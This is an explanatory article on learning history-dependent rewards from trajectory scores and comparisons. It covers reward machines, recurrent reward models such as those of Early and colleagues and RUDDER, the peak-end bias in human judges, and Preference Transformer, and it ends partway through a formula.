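# Learning history-dependent preferences with a single sequence model instead of an explicit automaton

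## What does it mean for a preference to depend on the whole trajectory?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step. In the standard setting, it depends only on the current state of the environment and the agent's action. Researchers call such a reward Markovian. Many ordinary preferences do not fit this setting. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of serving food, which should earn a reward only if the diner washed their hands earlier and has touched nothing dirty since. The serving looks the same either way, so the reward must depend on what happened before it.

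A reward that also depends on earlier events is non-Markovian, and an agent that treats it as Markovian makes predictable mistakes. In Gaon and Brafman's other example, a robot should bring coffee only when somebody has asked for it. A robot with no record of the request may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make.

An engineer can give an agent such a preference by writing the temporal rule as an automaton, a small machine with named states. Alternatively, people can judge whole stretches of behaviour, and a single neural network can learn to reproduce their judgements and perhaps the rule behind them. Nobody then has to state the rule, but it is unclear what rule, if any, the network has learned.

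### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces in one episode. A segment is a contiguous piece of a trajectory, and the total reward along either is its return. Programmers usually write the reward function by hand, which is easy for a game score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg. In reward learning, a judge instead evaluates behaviour, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the judgments. The judge may score each trajectory or pick the better of two. Both kinds of judgment are called trajectory-level labels because they don't identify which steps were good.

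Most later work on comparisons follows the pattern that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. One network learned a reward r(s, a) for each state s and action a from the answers, while another, the policy, learned to act so as to maximise that reward. The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write G(A) for the sum of r(s, a) over segment A, and A ≻ B for "the judge prefers A to B". Then

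P(A ≻ B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)))).

Only the difference between the two returns matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Chess players will recognise the Elo rating system, to which Christiano and colleagues compare it. Training adjusts the reward network to make the recorded answers probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

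loss = −[y ln P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) ln P(B ≻ A)],

averaged over all comparisons, where y is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and ½ for a tie.

The sum inside G is based on the assumption that a person assesses each state-action pair independently and then adds up the assessments accurately, giving each equal weight (Bewley and Lecue, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, 2021). Researchers still build on per-step rewards of this kind. For example, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maps each step's features to a number and aggregates the numbers over a clip. But *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a recent shift towards models that take the whole sequence as input, on the grounds that human preferences often depend on context.

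### A preference that no sum can express

A simplified version of a task from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) shows what we lose by making the assumption. In the task, a treasure is worth something only to an agent that has already picked up a key. In this version, a hall connects two rooms, one with the key and one with the treasure, and the recorded state is only the room the agent is in.

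| Step | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall, go to key room | hall, go to treasure room |
| 2 | key room, leave | treasure room, leave |
| 3 | hall, go to treasure room | hall, go to key room |
| 4 | treasure room, leave | key room, leave |

The judge prefers A, where the agent had the key when it reached the treasure. But the two trajectories contain the same four state-action pairs in a different order. The totals are equal whatever values r assigns to those pairs, so G(A) − G(B) = 0 and the predicted preference is 0.5, no better than chance. The loss on the comparison is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, about 0.693.

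More data does not help, because the difference G(A) − G(B) is zero for every setting of the network's weights. Its gradient is therefore also zero, so even a million copies of the comparison would not change the weights. Noisy labels do not explain the failure either. If the judge picked A only nine times in ten, a model that could tell the trajectories apart would reach a loss of about 0.325, while the summed model would stay at 0.693. Christiano and colleagues allow for a judge who answers at random 10% of the time, but this adjustment leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged.

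Discounting, which shrinks later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, breaks the tie. Christiano and colleagues remark that their undiscounted formula could be read as describing a judge who is indifferent to when things happen, and that explicit discounting would also be a reasonable choice. Here, though, a discounted model can reproduce the judge's answer only by assigning a higher value to the key than to the treasure, which is the wrong rule. Let x be the discounted value of a trip to the key room, counted from the start of the trip, and y the value of a trip to the treasure room. Then G(A) = x + γ²y and G(B) = y + γ²x, so A has the higher return only if x is larger than y. But if x is larger than y, a trajectory with two trips to the key room and none to the treasure room has a return of x + γ²x, which is higher than A's.

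A richer state solves the problem. If the state includes a yes-or-no entry for "has the key", the treasure room with the key and the treasure room without it are different states, and a reward of 1 for the former gives G(A) = 1 and G(B) = 0. The predicted preference rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.313. Multiplying the reward by five brings the loss below 0.01. A simpler way to enrich the state is to include a window of recent observations. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the preceding four observations. That would be enough for trajectory A, where the key comes two steps before the treasure, but it would fail if the agent stayed in the hall long enough for the key to drop out of the window.

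Whether a Markovian reward can express a preference therefore depends on the choice of state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some orderings over trajectories, and some over behaviours, cannot be captured by any Markovian reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these results concern rewards defined on the state space used to describe the environment's dynamics, and that a richer state can eliminate a counterexample.

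A preference can depend on the whole trajectory even when the order of events doesn't matter. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a preference in the form of an exclusive "or". Suppose an agent goes left or right twice, and a judge prefers one of each, in either order, to two the same. If each choice at each turn earns its own reward, the two mixed sequences together contain the same four rewards as the two uniform sequences, so the mixed ones cannot both score higher than both uniform ones. A sum of separate rewards cannot represent this preference because the value of the second choice depends on the first.

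### Adding the memory by hand

Somebody who knew the rule supplied the entry "has the key". A reward machine is a systematic way of writing such knowledge down. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton that also outputs rewards. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time. A reward machine reads predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as "at the key". A labelling function takes a raw step of the environment (state, action, next state) and returns the set of predicates that are true of it. The definition also includes a set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states, a rule for the reward, and possibly some terminal states at which the episode stops.

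For the key and the treasure, two machine states are enough. The machine starts in u₀, which stands for "no key yet".

| Machine state | Predicate true on arrival | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key yet) | none, or "at the treasure" | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ (no key yet) | "at the key" | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (has the key) | none, or "at the key" | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (has the key) | "at the treasure" | u₁ | 1 |

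Trajectory A takes the machine from u₀ to u₁ at the key room and earns 1 at the treasure. In trajectory B, the machine is still in u₀ when the agent reaches the treasure, so the reward is 0, and the later move to u₁ does not change it.

(Definitions vary a little. In *RM-VLM* (2026) the reward depends only on the pair of machine states before and after a step, so the two loops at u₁ would have to earn the same amount, and the machine would need a third state to mark arrival at the treasure.)

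The agent needs the machine's state as well as its own position, since the right move from the hall depends on whether it has the key. Pairing the two gives the product state space. Three rooms and two machine states make six pairs, but (key room, u₀) cannot occur because entering the key room moves the machine to u₁. Trajectory A becomes (hall, u₀), (key room, u₁), (hall, u₁), (treasure room, u₁), and trajectory B becomes (hall, u₀), (treasure room, u₀), (hall, u₀), (key room, u₁). The two no longer contain the same states in a different order. Only A contains (treasure room, u₁), so a reward on the current pair distinguishes them, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs solves the original problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make a non-Markovian reward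 Markovian again.

Whoever writes the machine also has to decide how to score trajectories that the judge didn't compare. Suppose an agent visits the treasure, then the key, then the treasure again. The machine above gives it 1. A stricter machine gives it 0, because touching the treasure without the key sends the agent to a third state it can never leave. Both machines are consistent with the judge's comparison of A and B.

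### Letting a network find the memory

A neural network can carry the same memory without any named states. A recurrent network reads a trajectory one step at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at every step. One number is enough here. Let k be 1 in the key room and 0 elsewhere, let g be 1 in the treasure room and 0 elsewhere, and let ReLU(z) be the standard network operation that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Starting from h = 0, compute at each step

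new h = h + ReLU(k − h), reward = ReLU(g + new h − 1).

The number h changes to 1 at the key and stays there, and the reward is 1 only when g and h are both 1. Trajectory A gets rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 and trajectory B gets 0, 0, 0, 0, the same as with the machine.

These weights are hand-picked to show that a solution exists. In practice, training has to find them from random starting values, using only the judge's verdicts. The designer of a reward machine supplies the predicates, the labelling function, the states and the transitions, although some algorithms, such as Gaon and Brafman's, learn the states and transitions from data, whereas the designer of the network supplies the raw states and the length of the vector. Nobody defines a "has the key" predicate for the network, and no part of it has that label after training. If the network does keep track of the key, it does so somewhere in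 a list of real numbers.

A monolithic reward model is a single learned network that maps a trajectory, or its history so far, to reward, with no separate symbolic part for the temporal structure. Christiano and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a recurrent network could be used when the reward depends on the whole sequence of observations. Early and colleagues built such models from LSTMs, recurrent networks designed to hold information over many steps. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used a transformer, which has direct access to earlier steps instead of carrying a running summary.

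### The general form

Early and colleagues write the return of a trajectory as

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The function δ updates the hidden state h at each step, and the function R computes the reward from the state, the action and the updated h. Both functions and the starting value h₀ are unknown. If h never changes, the formula reduces to the Markovian sum. If h is the state of a finite automaton, the formula describes a reward machine, and if h is a vector inside a trained network, it describes a recurrent reward model. Learning from scores means choosing R, δ and h₀ to minimise the squared difference between predicted and given returns. Learning from comparisons uses the same predicted return G in the Bradley-Terry formula.

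The sum that remains in the formula is not much of a restriction. If h stores the entire history and R is the amount by which the latest step changed the judge's overall verdict, the changes add up to the final verdict, whatever it was based on. The questions that matter are how small h can be and whether training can find a good δ.

The hidden state must still not influence the environment. Early and colleagues describe h as part of a second system that observes events without affecting them. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, a 2025 paper, makes the same distinction by defining decision processes that are non-Markovian in their rewards, their transitions, or both. A locked door that opens only for an agent with the key would make the transitions non-Markovian if the record omits the key. In the example, the treasure room is open to everyone, and only the reward for being there depends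 on the past.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, observed that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and that a designer can always encode enough history in the state but will find it hard to do by hand. They attached values to formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this happened at some earlier point", and gave an algorithm that automatically converts the result into an equivalent Markovian problem. The unconverted problem is called a non-Markovian reward decision process. It is an ordinary decision process, except that the reward is a function of the entire history of states and actions. Gaon and Brafman note that an arbitrary function of the history is too complex for practical use, because there are infinitely many possible histories. Researchers therefore restricted themselves to rewards with a finite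 description, which led them to use automata. A monolithic model is instead restricted to rewards that a network of its size can compute and learn.

### A missing fact, or a trait of the judge?

So far, h has been a fact about the world that the judge can see but the record leaves out, such as whether the agent has the key. Early and colleagues point out that h may also be a feature of the judge, such as mood, fading memory, or a bias in how people add up the parts of an experience. They find this second interpretation more interesting, and it has some support in psychology.

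According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. This conflicts with summation over time, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) discuss as an appealingly simple model of how people evaluate an episode, and which Bradley-Terry reward learning assumes. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about a degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the discomfort of the shorter trial plus more. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly eased by the end, 17 chose the longer trial.

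An earlier study described in the same paper is more relevant to reward learning, because its subjects judged somebody else's experience from a record. They read series of discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and gave each series an overall evaluation. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though its ratings add up to 19 rather than 15. The average of the peak and final ratings is 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one, and an unweighted combination of those two ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgements.

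It is uncertain how far the peak-end effect carries over to people who compare robot clips. The effect itself is solid. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall evaluations, with almost no effect of duration. But it also found that the plain average of an experience predicts evaluations about as well, and when two clips have equal length, ranking them by average gives the same order as ranking them by sum. The evidence is also weaker for calmer episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites work in three national samples in which people rating a whole day largely ignored its ending. Bewley and Lecue present the peak-end rule as a risk whenever a judge watches a moving clip, which seems to be as strong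 a claim as the evidence supports.

Some preferences depart from the plain sum of rewards without requiring memory. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that people comparing segments also care how promising the start and end states are, apart from the reward in between. The difference in promise between those states is a sum of step-by-step changes, so a reward on single transitions can capture it. This difference could not distinguish A from B, since both start in the hall and end by stepping back into it.

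The choice between the two readings matters when someone trains an agent on the result. Early and colleagues call it a matter of taste because the mathematics is identical, and for fitting a given set of labels they are right. Suppose the judge values the treasure at 1 and everything else, including the key, at 0, and follows the peak-end rule. Trajectory A peaks and ends at the treasure, so it scores 1. Trajectory B peaks at the treasure but ends at the key, so it scores ½, and this judge also prefers A. If an agent walks straight to the treasure without fetching the key, its trajectory is worth 0 if h stands for the key. If h stands for the judge's memory, it is worth 1, the same as A for half the walking. The preference for A over B fits both readings, but a comparison that includes the keyless trajectory can distinguish them.

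When h is a bias, someone also has to decide whether the agent should cater to it. Kahneman and colleagues called their students' choice a mistake, but doctors have made use of the same bias. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors prolonged colonoscopies by leaving the instrument still for a short while at the end. Patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and returned more often for repeat examinations, which is good for their health. Armitage objects that doctors who do this without telling patients fail to respect their autonomy. An agent trained to maximise remembered scores would face the same trade-off between benefit and autonomy, without a doctor to weigh it.

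Early and colleagues leave that question open, but argue that the reward model should include the bias either way. In the discomfort ratings, a model without memory can rank 2-5-8-4 above 2-5-8 only by giving a reading of 4 a positive value, and it would then favor prolonging mild discomfort for as long as possible. A model with memory can instead attribute the effect to the judge's memory. Training on the labels alone will not ensure this, because many pairs of R and δ produce the same returns, so the labels don't determine which part of the fitted model is the judge's preference and which part is the judge's memory.

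## How can a recurrent network learn such a reward from trajectory scores?

A network trained only on scores for whole trajectories must learn both the value of each step and the memory on which that value depends. Early and colleagues gave the first general treatment of this problem, after noticing that machine-learning researchers had already studied a closely related one.

### Bags and instances

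Learning a reward from trajectory scores is related to multiple instance learning, in which labels belong to groups of items. The groups are called bags and the items instances. In the standard version, which *SafeMIL* (2025) defines, each instance is positive or negative, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance, and the learner sees only the bags' labels. In pathology, for example, a bag may be a scanned tissue slide and its instances small patches of that slide. *PPGuide* (2026) uses a multiple instance learning model to sort short chunks of robot behaviour into those relevant to success, those relevant to failure, and the rest.

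Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag and its state-action pairs as the instances. The return is the bag's label, and the rewards for individual steps are the missing instance labels. Unlike in standard multiple-instance learning, the bag's label is the sum of the instance labels, and the order of the instances matters. If order were ignored, trajectories A and B from the key-and-treasure example would be the same bag.

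As before, training minimises the squared error (G − Ĝ)² between the given and predicted returns. Its derivative with respect to each predicted step reward r̂ₜ is −2(G − Ĝ), the same for every step. When the network underestimates a trajectory's return, training therefore pushes up the predicted rewards of all its steps equally, including those that contributed nothing. Training can distinguish these steps only through contrast with other trajectories. If some trajectories that visit the treasure score well and others score 0, depending on whether the agent went to the key first, the network can reduce its error by remembering whether the agent has visited the key.

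### Rewards by subtraction

An LSTM had already turned whole-episode returns into step rewards three years earlier, for a different purpose. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, wanted to speed up learning in tasks where the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Their LSTM reads an episode and predicts, at every step, the return of the whole episode. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

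r̂ₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁, with ĝ₀ = 0.

These differences add up to the final prediction, because everything in between cancels. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes the training loss for a trajectory of T steps as

loss = (ĝ_T − G)² + λ × (average over all steps of (ĝₜ − G)²),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term compares every intermediate prediction with the eventual return, so ĝₜ becomes an estimate of how the episode will end, given what has happened so far.

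Suppose the data contain equal numbers of trajectory A, with return 1, and trajectory B, with return 0. The first step distinguishes them, since the agent heads for the key room in A and the treasure room in B. A well-trained network therefore predicts 1, 1, 1, 1 along A, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The hand-built network described earlier gave rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1. Both sequences have the right total, but RUDDER immediately rewards the decision that settled the outcome, and an agent learns faster from an immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward within each episode leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the total stays the same.

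Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm raised final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered them in 23. The gains were much larger in the four games selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, the average score rose from 56 to 192, and in Seaquest from 1,616 to 4,770.

RUDDER assumes that the original task is Markovian and was not designed for preferences that depend on history. In a Markovian task, the last state already contains whatever the final reward depends on, so the LSTM could predict the return from that state without using the earlier actions that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore feed it the differences between consecutive states. In the problem Early and colleagues studied, by contrast, the state never contains some of the information the reward depends on, so the network has to remember it.

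### Four networks, from no memory to a separate memory

Early and colleagues compared four networks. Each has a feature extractor, which turns a state-action pair into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns numbers into a prediction.

The simplest model is the Markovian baseline. Its head computes a reward from the features of each step alone, and the predicted return is the sum of these rewards.

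The other three networks place an LSTM between the extractor and the head. An LSTM stores information in memory cells, and updates each one at every step by the rule

new c = f × c + i × z,

where z is a candidate value computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes. With f near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps its content. To remember a key, a cell needs to open its input gate i in the key zone and hold f near 1 afterwards. The hidden state is a squashed copy of the cells, scaled by a third gate.

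In the **embedding-space LSTM**, a design from multiple instance learning, the head sees only the hidden state after the last step and predicts the return directly. The network has a memory but doesn't produce step rewards. Early and colleagues recover them afterwards by applying the head to the hidden state at every step and taking the differences between consecutive predictions, as in RUDDER. But their training loss has no term for the intermediate predictions. If the true return is 1, a network that predicts 0, 7, −3 and 1 has zero training error, even though the implied rewards are 0, 7, −10 and 4.

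The **instance-space LSTM** fixes this by having its head predict a reward at each step. The predicted return is the sum of these rewards, so training the network to predict the return also trains its reward predictions.

The hidden state is the head's only input, so it still has to hold both the memory and everything relevant about the current step, such as the agent's position. The fourth network adds a **skip connection**, which passes the current step's features directly to the head alongside the hidden state. The hidden state then needs to represent only the past. In the largest version, the head takes 64 features and two hidden numbers as input. The hand-built network for the key and the treasure also had this form, since its reward formula used both the current room and the memory h.

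Early and colleagues considered transformers a less natural fit, because a transformer has no hidden state that it carries forward from step to step.

### Five tasks with something to remember

Four of the tasks take place in a square where the agent sees only its own position. At each of 100 steps, it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, with some random noise. The fifth task is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent controls a landing craft with two engines. This version lasts up to 500 steps.

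| Task | What earns reward | What the state leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Each step in the treasure zone: −1 up to step 50, +1 afterwards | The time |
| Moving | +1 for each step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | The zone's position and direction |
| Key | +1 for each step in the treasure zone after a visit to the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | For each step in the treasure zone, the current charge, which grows by 0.02 per step in a charging zone, up to 1 | The charge |
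| Lunar Lander | Resting on the landing pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | Time spent on the pad |

In these experiments, exact returns came from an oracle, a program that knew the true reward, rather than from human judges. For each of the four navigation tasks, Early and colleagues generated trajectories with random actions and kept 5,000, limiting how many could have the same kind of outcome. In Lunar Lander, random actions rarely land the spacecraft, so they reused 9,762 trajectories from agents that had trained on the oracle's reward.

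### How well the networks recovered returns and rewards

The first table shows the mean squared error on the returns of unseen trajectories.

| Return error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian baseline | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
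| LSTM with skip connection | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

(The navigation figures average ten training runs. The Lunar Lander figures average the best five of ten, with returns divided by 100.)

Memory greatly reduces the error on every task. On Key, the typical error, taken as the square root of the figure in the table, falls from about 2.8 points to about 0.6. On Timer, it falls from 11.4 to 0.8 with the skip connection. The baseline can assign only one value to each position, so on Timer it has to give the treasure a value between −1 and +1. The three LSTMs perform almost equally well on Key, where the differences between them are about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. Moving is the hardest navigation task for the best network, which has to track a continuously changing position.

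Control experiments on short artificial sequences support the idea that the baseline fails because it lacks memory. The baseline did well when each item in a sequence showed whether a switch was on. It failed when the items showed only presses of the switch, so that the network had to keep track of whether the switch was on.

The errors on single-step rewards give a different picture.

| Step-reward error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander (× 10⁻⁵) |
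|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian baseline | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| LSTM with skip connection | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

The embedding-space LSTM predicts returns well but often gets the rewards badly wrong. On Timer, its typical error is about 10 points per step, although no true reward exceeds 1 in magnitude. Every training trajectory in that task had 100 steps, so the head was trained only on hidden states from step 100, but the subtraction also applies it to hidden states from earlier steps.

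The instance-space LSTM is far better in this respect, but on Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander it is no better than the baseline. Even the skip connection barely improves on the baseline's step error in Lunar Lander, though it cuts the return error by more than three quarters. This is possible because step errors add up over an episode when they are in the same direction and cancel when they are in opposite directions. A network can therefore predict the right returns while assigning reward to the wrong steps. With human scores, researchers could measure only the return error, because they would have no true step rewards to check against.

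### Agents trained on the learned reward

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards from the three LSTMs. Each LSTM ran alongside the environment, and its hidden state was added to the agent's observations, just as a reward machine's state is part of the product state space. They used the oracle to score the results. For comparison, they also trained agents on the oracle's reward, with or without access to the oracle's hidden state.

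Agents without hidden state did poorly. Among the learned models, the LSTM with the skip connection produced the best agents. The differences were clearest in Lunar Lander, where agents trained with any of the three LSTMs eventually learned to land and stay on the pad. Those trained with the skip-connection LSTM also learned to take off again and hover, earning around 200 points for this at their best, while the others almost never earned any hovering points.

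On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection model did better, by the oracle's own measure, than agents trained on the oracle's reward and hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state is easier for an agent to use. The reason may simply be scale. They append the hidden state to the agent's observations, and neural networks often learn poorly from inputs on very different scales. The oracle's hidden state is a count that runs up to 100 or 50 in these two tasks, while in the other three it consists of numbers no larger than 1. An LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1.

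In Lunar Lander, the learned reward also contained helpful errors. The true reward is the same throughout the hover zone, but the model gave more reward in the upper half, where a wobbling craft is less likely to drop out. It also gave small negative rewards near the edges of the screen, where episodes end early, and some reward on the way up from the pad. These errors may come from correlations in the data. If craft that flew higher also hovered for longer, a model trained on trajectory totals would have trouble separating the effect of height from that of hovering.

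### Wrong labels

To imitate unreliable judges, Early and colleagues swapped the scores of some trajectories in the four navigation tasks. The LSTM with the skip connection stayed the most accurate in most cases. Except for the step rewards on Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before it did as badly as the Markovian baseline with perfect labels.

This is encouraging about careless judges, but it doesn't test biased ones. Swapped scores are random errors, so they tend to cancel out over many trajectories. A judge who follows the peak-end rule errs in the same direction every time, and a network with memory can learn that bias along with the preference.

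### Looking at the hidden state

The hidden states had only two dimensions, so Early and colleagues could plot them directly. For the LSTM with the skip connection, the plots match the tasks closely. In Timer, the states lie along a curve that follows the passage of time, with a sparse stretch around step 50, when the treasure changes sign. In Key, states with and without the key form separate regions, which divide further by the agent's horizontal position. The rule doesn't depend on that position, so the network stored more than it needed. The plots show the best of the ten trained networks for each task. They are less orderly for the other two LSTMs.

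To test how the network would respond to unusual behaviour, which a plot of existing data can't show, Early and colleagues wrote probe trajectories by hand and followed the hidden state along them. In Charger, charging for longer makes each later step in the treasure zone more valuable but leaves time for fewer of them. The probes included a well-timed charge (true return 44.2), one that was too short (33.6), and one that continued after the charge was full (30.0). The hidden state tracked the charge level in each.

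A probe of the Key model revealed a serious error. The agent went straight to the treasure without the key and stayed there. The hidden state was in the correct region at first, but it gradually drifted into the region for an agent with the key, where the model would have rewarded the agent for the treasure. This error can't occur with the reward machine for this rule, because only the key zone moves it out of its first state.

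The likely cause is how the trajectories were selected. Early and colleagues set quotas for three outcomes: no key, key but no treasure, and treasure after the key. They had no quota for long visits to the treasure without the key, so such trajectories were probably very rare. Agents in the data that had spent a long time in the treasure zone almost always had the key, and the network apparently learned to treat that time as a sign of having the key, in addition to learning the real rule. The return error on Key was low despite this problem because the test trajectories came from the same selection. Early and colleagues suggest adding a fourth quota for the missing case, but this requires someone who already knows the rule well enough to notice the gap.

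### How much the designers already knew

Early and colleagues gave the networks no predicates or automaton, but they used their own knowledge of the rules when designing the experiments. They chose two-dimensional hidden states because they knew that two numbers were enough for every task. With an unknown rule, a designer would have to guess the size, and a larger hidden state would be harder to plot. They also set quotas for selecting trajectories based on facts that the networks were supposed to learn, such as whether the agent had the key.

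On Lunar Lander, many networks got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to the 2.297 of the baseline without memory. The stuck networks tended to predict negative rewards in some places and compensate with larger positive ones elsewhere. Early and colleagues knew that no reward in this task is negative, so they changed the head's output function to discourage negative predictions. This helped, but they still discarded five of the ten runs for each network, and the published errors cover only the other five. They ranked the runs by step-reward error, which requires the true rewards. Ranking by return error would probably have led to a similar choice, since most of the discarded runs had got stuck.

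The labels were also unusually informative because they were exact returns. A person's judgement carries much less information, and few people could score thousands of trajectories on a consistent numerical scale. Early and colleagues describe learning from human labels as major future work. They note that people find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score them, though learning from comparisons would require a different loss. Kim and colleagues later included an LSTM as a baseline in their tests on human comparisons.

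### Later methods that learn from whole-episode scores

Much of the later work again uses rewards that depend only on the current step. In *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, Xiao and Jiao (2025) predict a mean and an uncertainty for each step's reward and choose them to make the observed return likely. With the uncertainty fixed and no added noise, their method reduces to the squared-error fit of a Markovian model. They motivate it with the finding that consecutive rewards are strongly correlated in many simulated robot tasks (0.92 for a hopping robot, for example). But a Markovian reward also produces such correlations whenever the state changes slowly. And because the predicted means and uncertainties depend only on the current state and action, the method would still predict equal average returns for A and B.

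Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, train a transformer on whole episodes to predict their returns. They then block its attention to all steps but one and take the output as that step's reward. These rewards need not add up to the return, and Holmes and Chi justify the method only by its practical results. It can learn from small sets of episodes in which the agent acted at random. However, it stores the rewards in a lookup table with one entry per state-action pair. This discards anything the transformer learned about the order of events, so an agent gets the same reward for the treasure with or without the key.

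In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025), the reward remains a function of the entire trajectory. A judge gives each episode one of K grades, and the probability of each grade depends on a list of features of the trajectory. Elahi and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall from the best possible policy over N episodes grows roughly with the square root of N, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the features and the environment's transition probabilities are known in advance. For the key and the treasure, somebody would have to supply a feature such as "reached the treasure after the key", which an LSTM is supposed to discover. The experiments are simulations in small grid worlds.

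Selvakumar (2026) compares RUDDER with a method that looks for causes explicitly. In the test task, one decision about repairing a watch determines a return that arrives 50 steps later. The explicit method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, and gives credit only to the decisions that changed them. It needed an average of 1,532 episodes over 20 runs, while RUDDER needed 3,327. This advantage depends on a small state in which every relevant fact is visible. The statistical test examines only recorded parts of the state, so it could not find a key that isn't recorded.

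Researchers have also applied these ideas to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts RUDDER to chains of reasoning, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the steps of a solution as instances in a bag.

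## What did Preference Transformer show, and did modelling history cause its gains?

The LSTMs in the previous experiments learned from exact scores supplied by a program. Kim and colleagues instead trained a transformer on comparisons made by people. They suspected that earlier methods needed so many human labels because of the usual assumption that people judge steps separately and weight them equally. Their model, Preference Transformer, drops this assumption. On several tasks, agents trained on its rewards did far better than agents trained on rewards from a Markovian network. But memory is only one of several differences between the transformer and the Markovian network.

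### How the transformer scores a segment

The input is a segment of H steps, with H = 100 in the main experiments. The network turns each state and each action into a list of 256 numbers and adds a learned code for its time step. A transformer then combines these lists using attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. The transformer is causal, meaning that position t can draw only on positions up to t, so its output xₜ summarises the segment so far.

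A final layer, which Kim and colleagues call the preference attention layer, computes a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a reward r̂ₜ from each xₜ. The query and key are lists of numbers, while the reward is a single number for step t. This reward can depend on history because xₜ contains information about earlier steps.

The queries and keys determine how much each step counts. The weight of step t is

wₜ = average over i of [exp(qᵢ · kₜ) / Σᵤ exp(qᵢ · kᵤ)],

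where i and u run over all steps of the segment. The product qᵢ · kₜ is large when query i matches key t, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The weights are not causal, so wₜ can also depend on what happens after step t. A fall at the end of a clip can change how much the beginning counts. The score of the segment is

G = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ,

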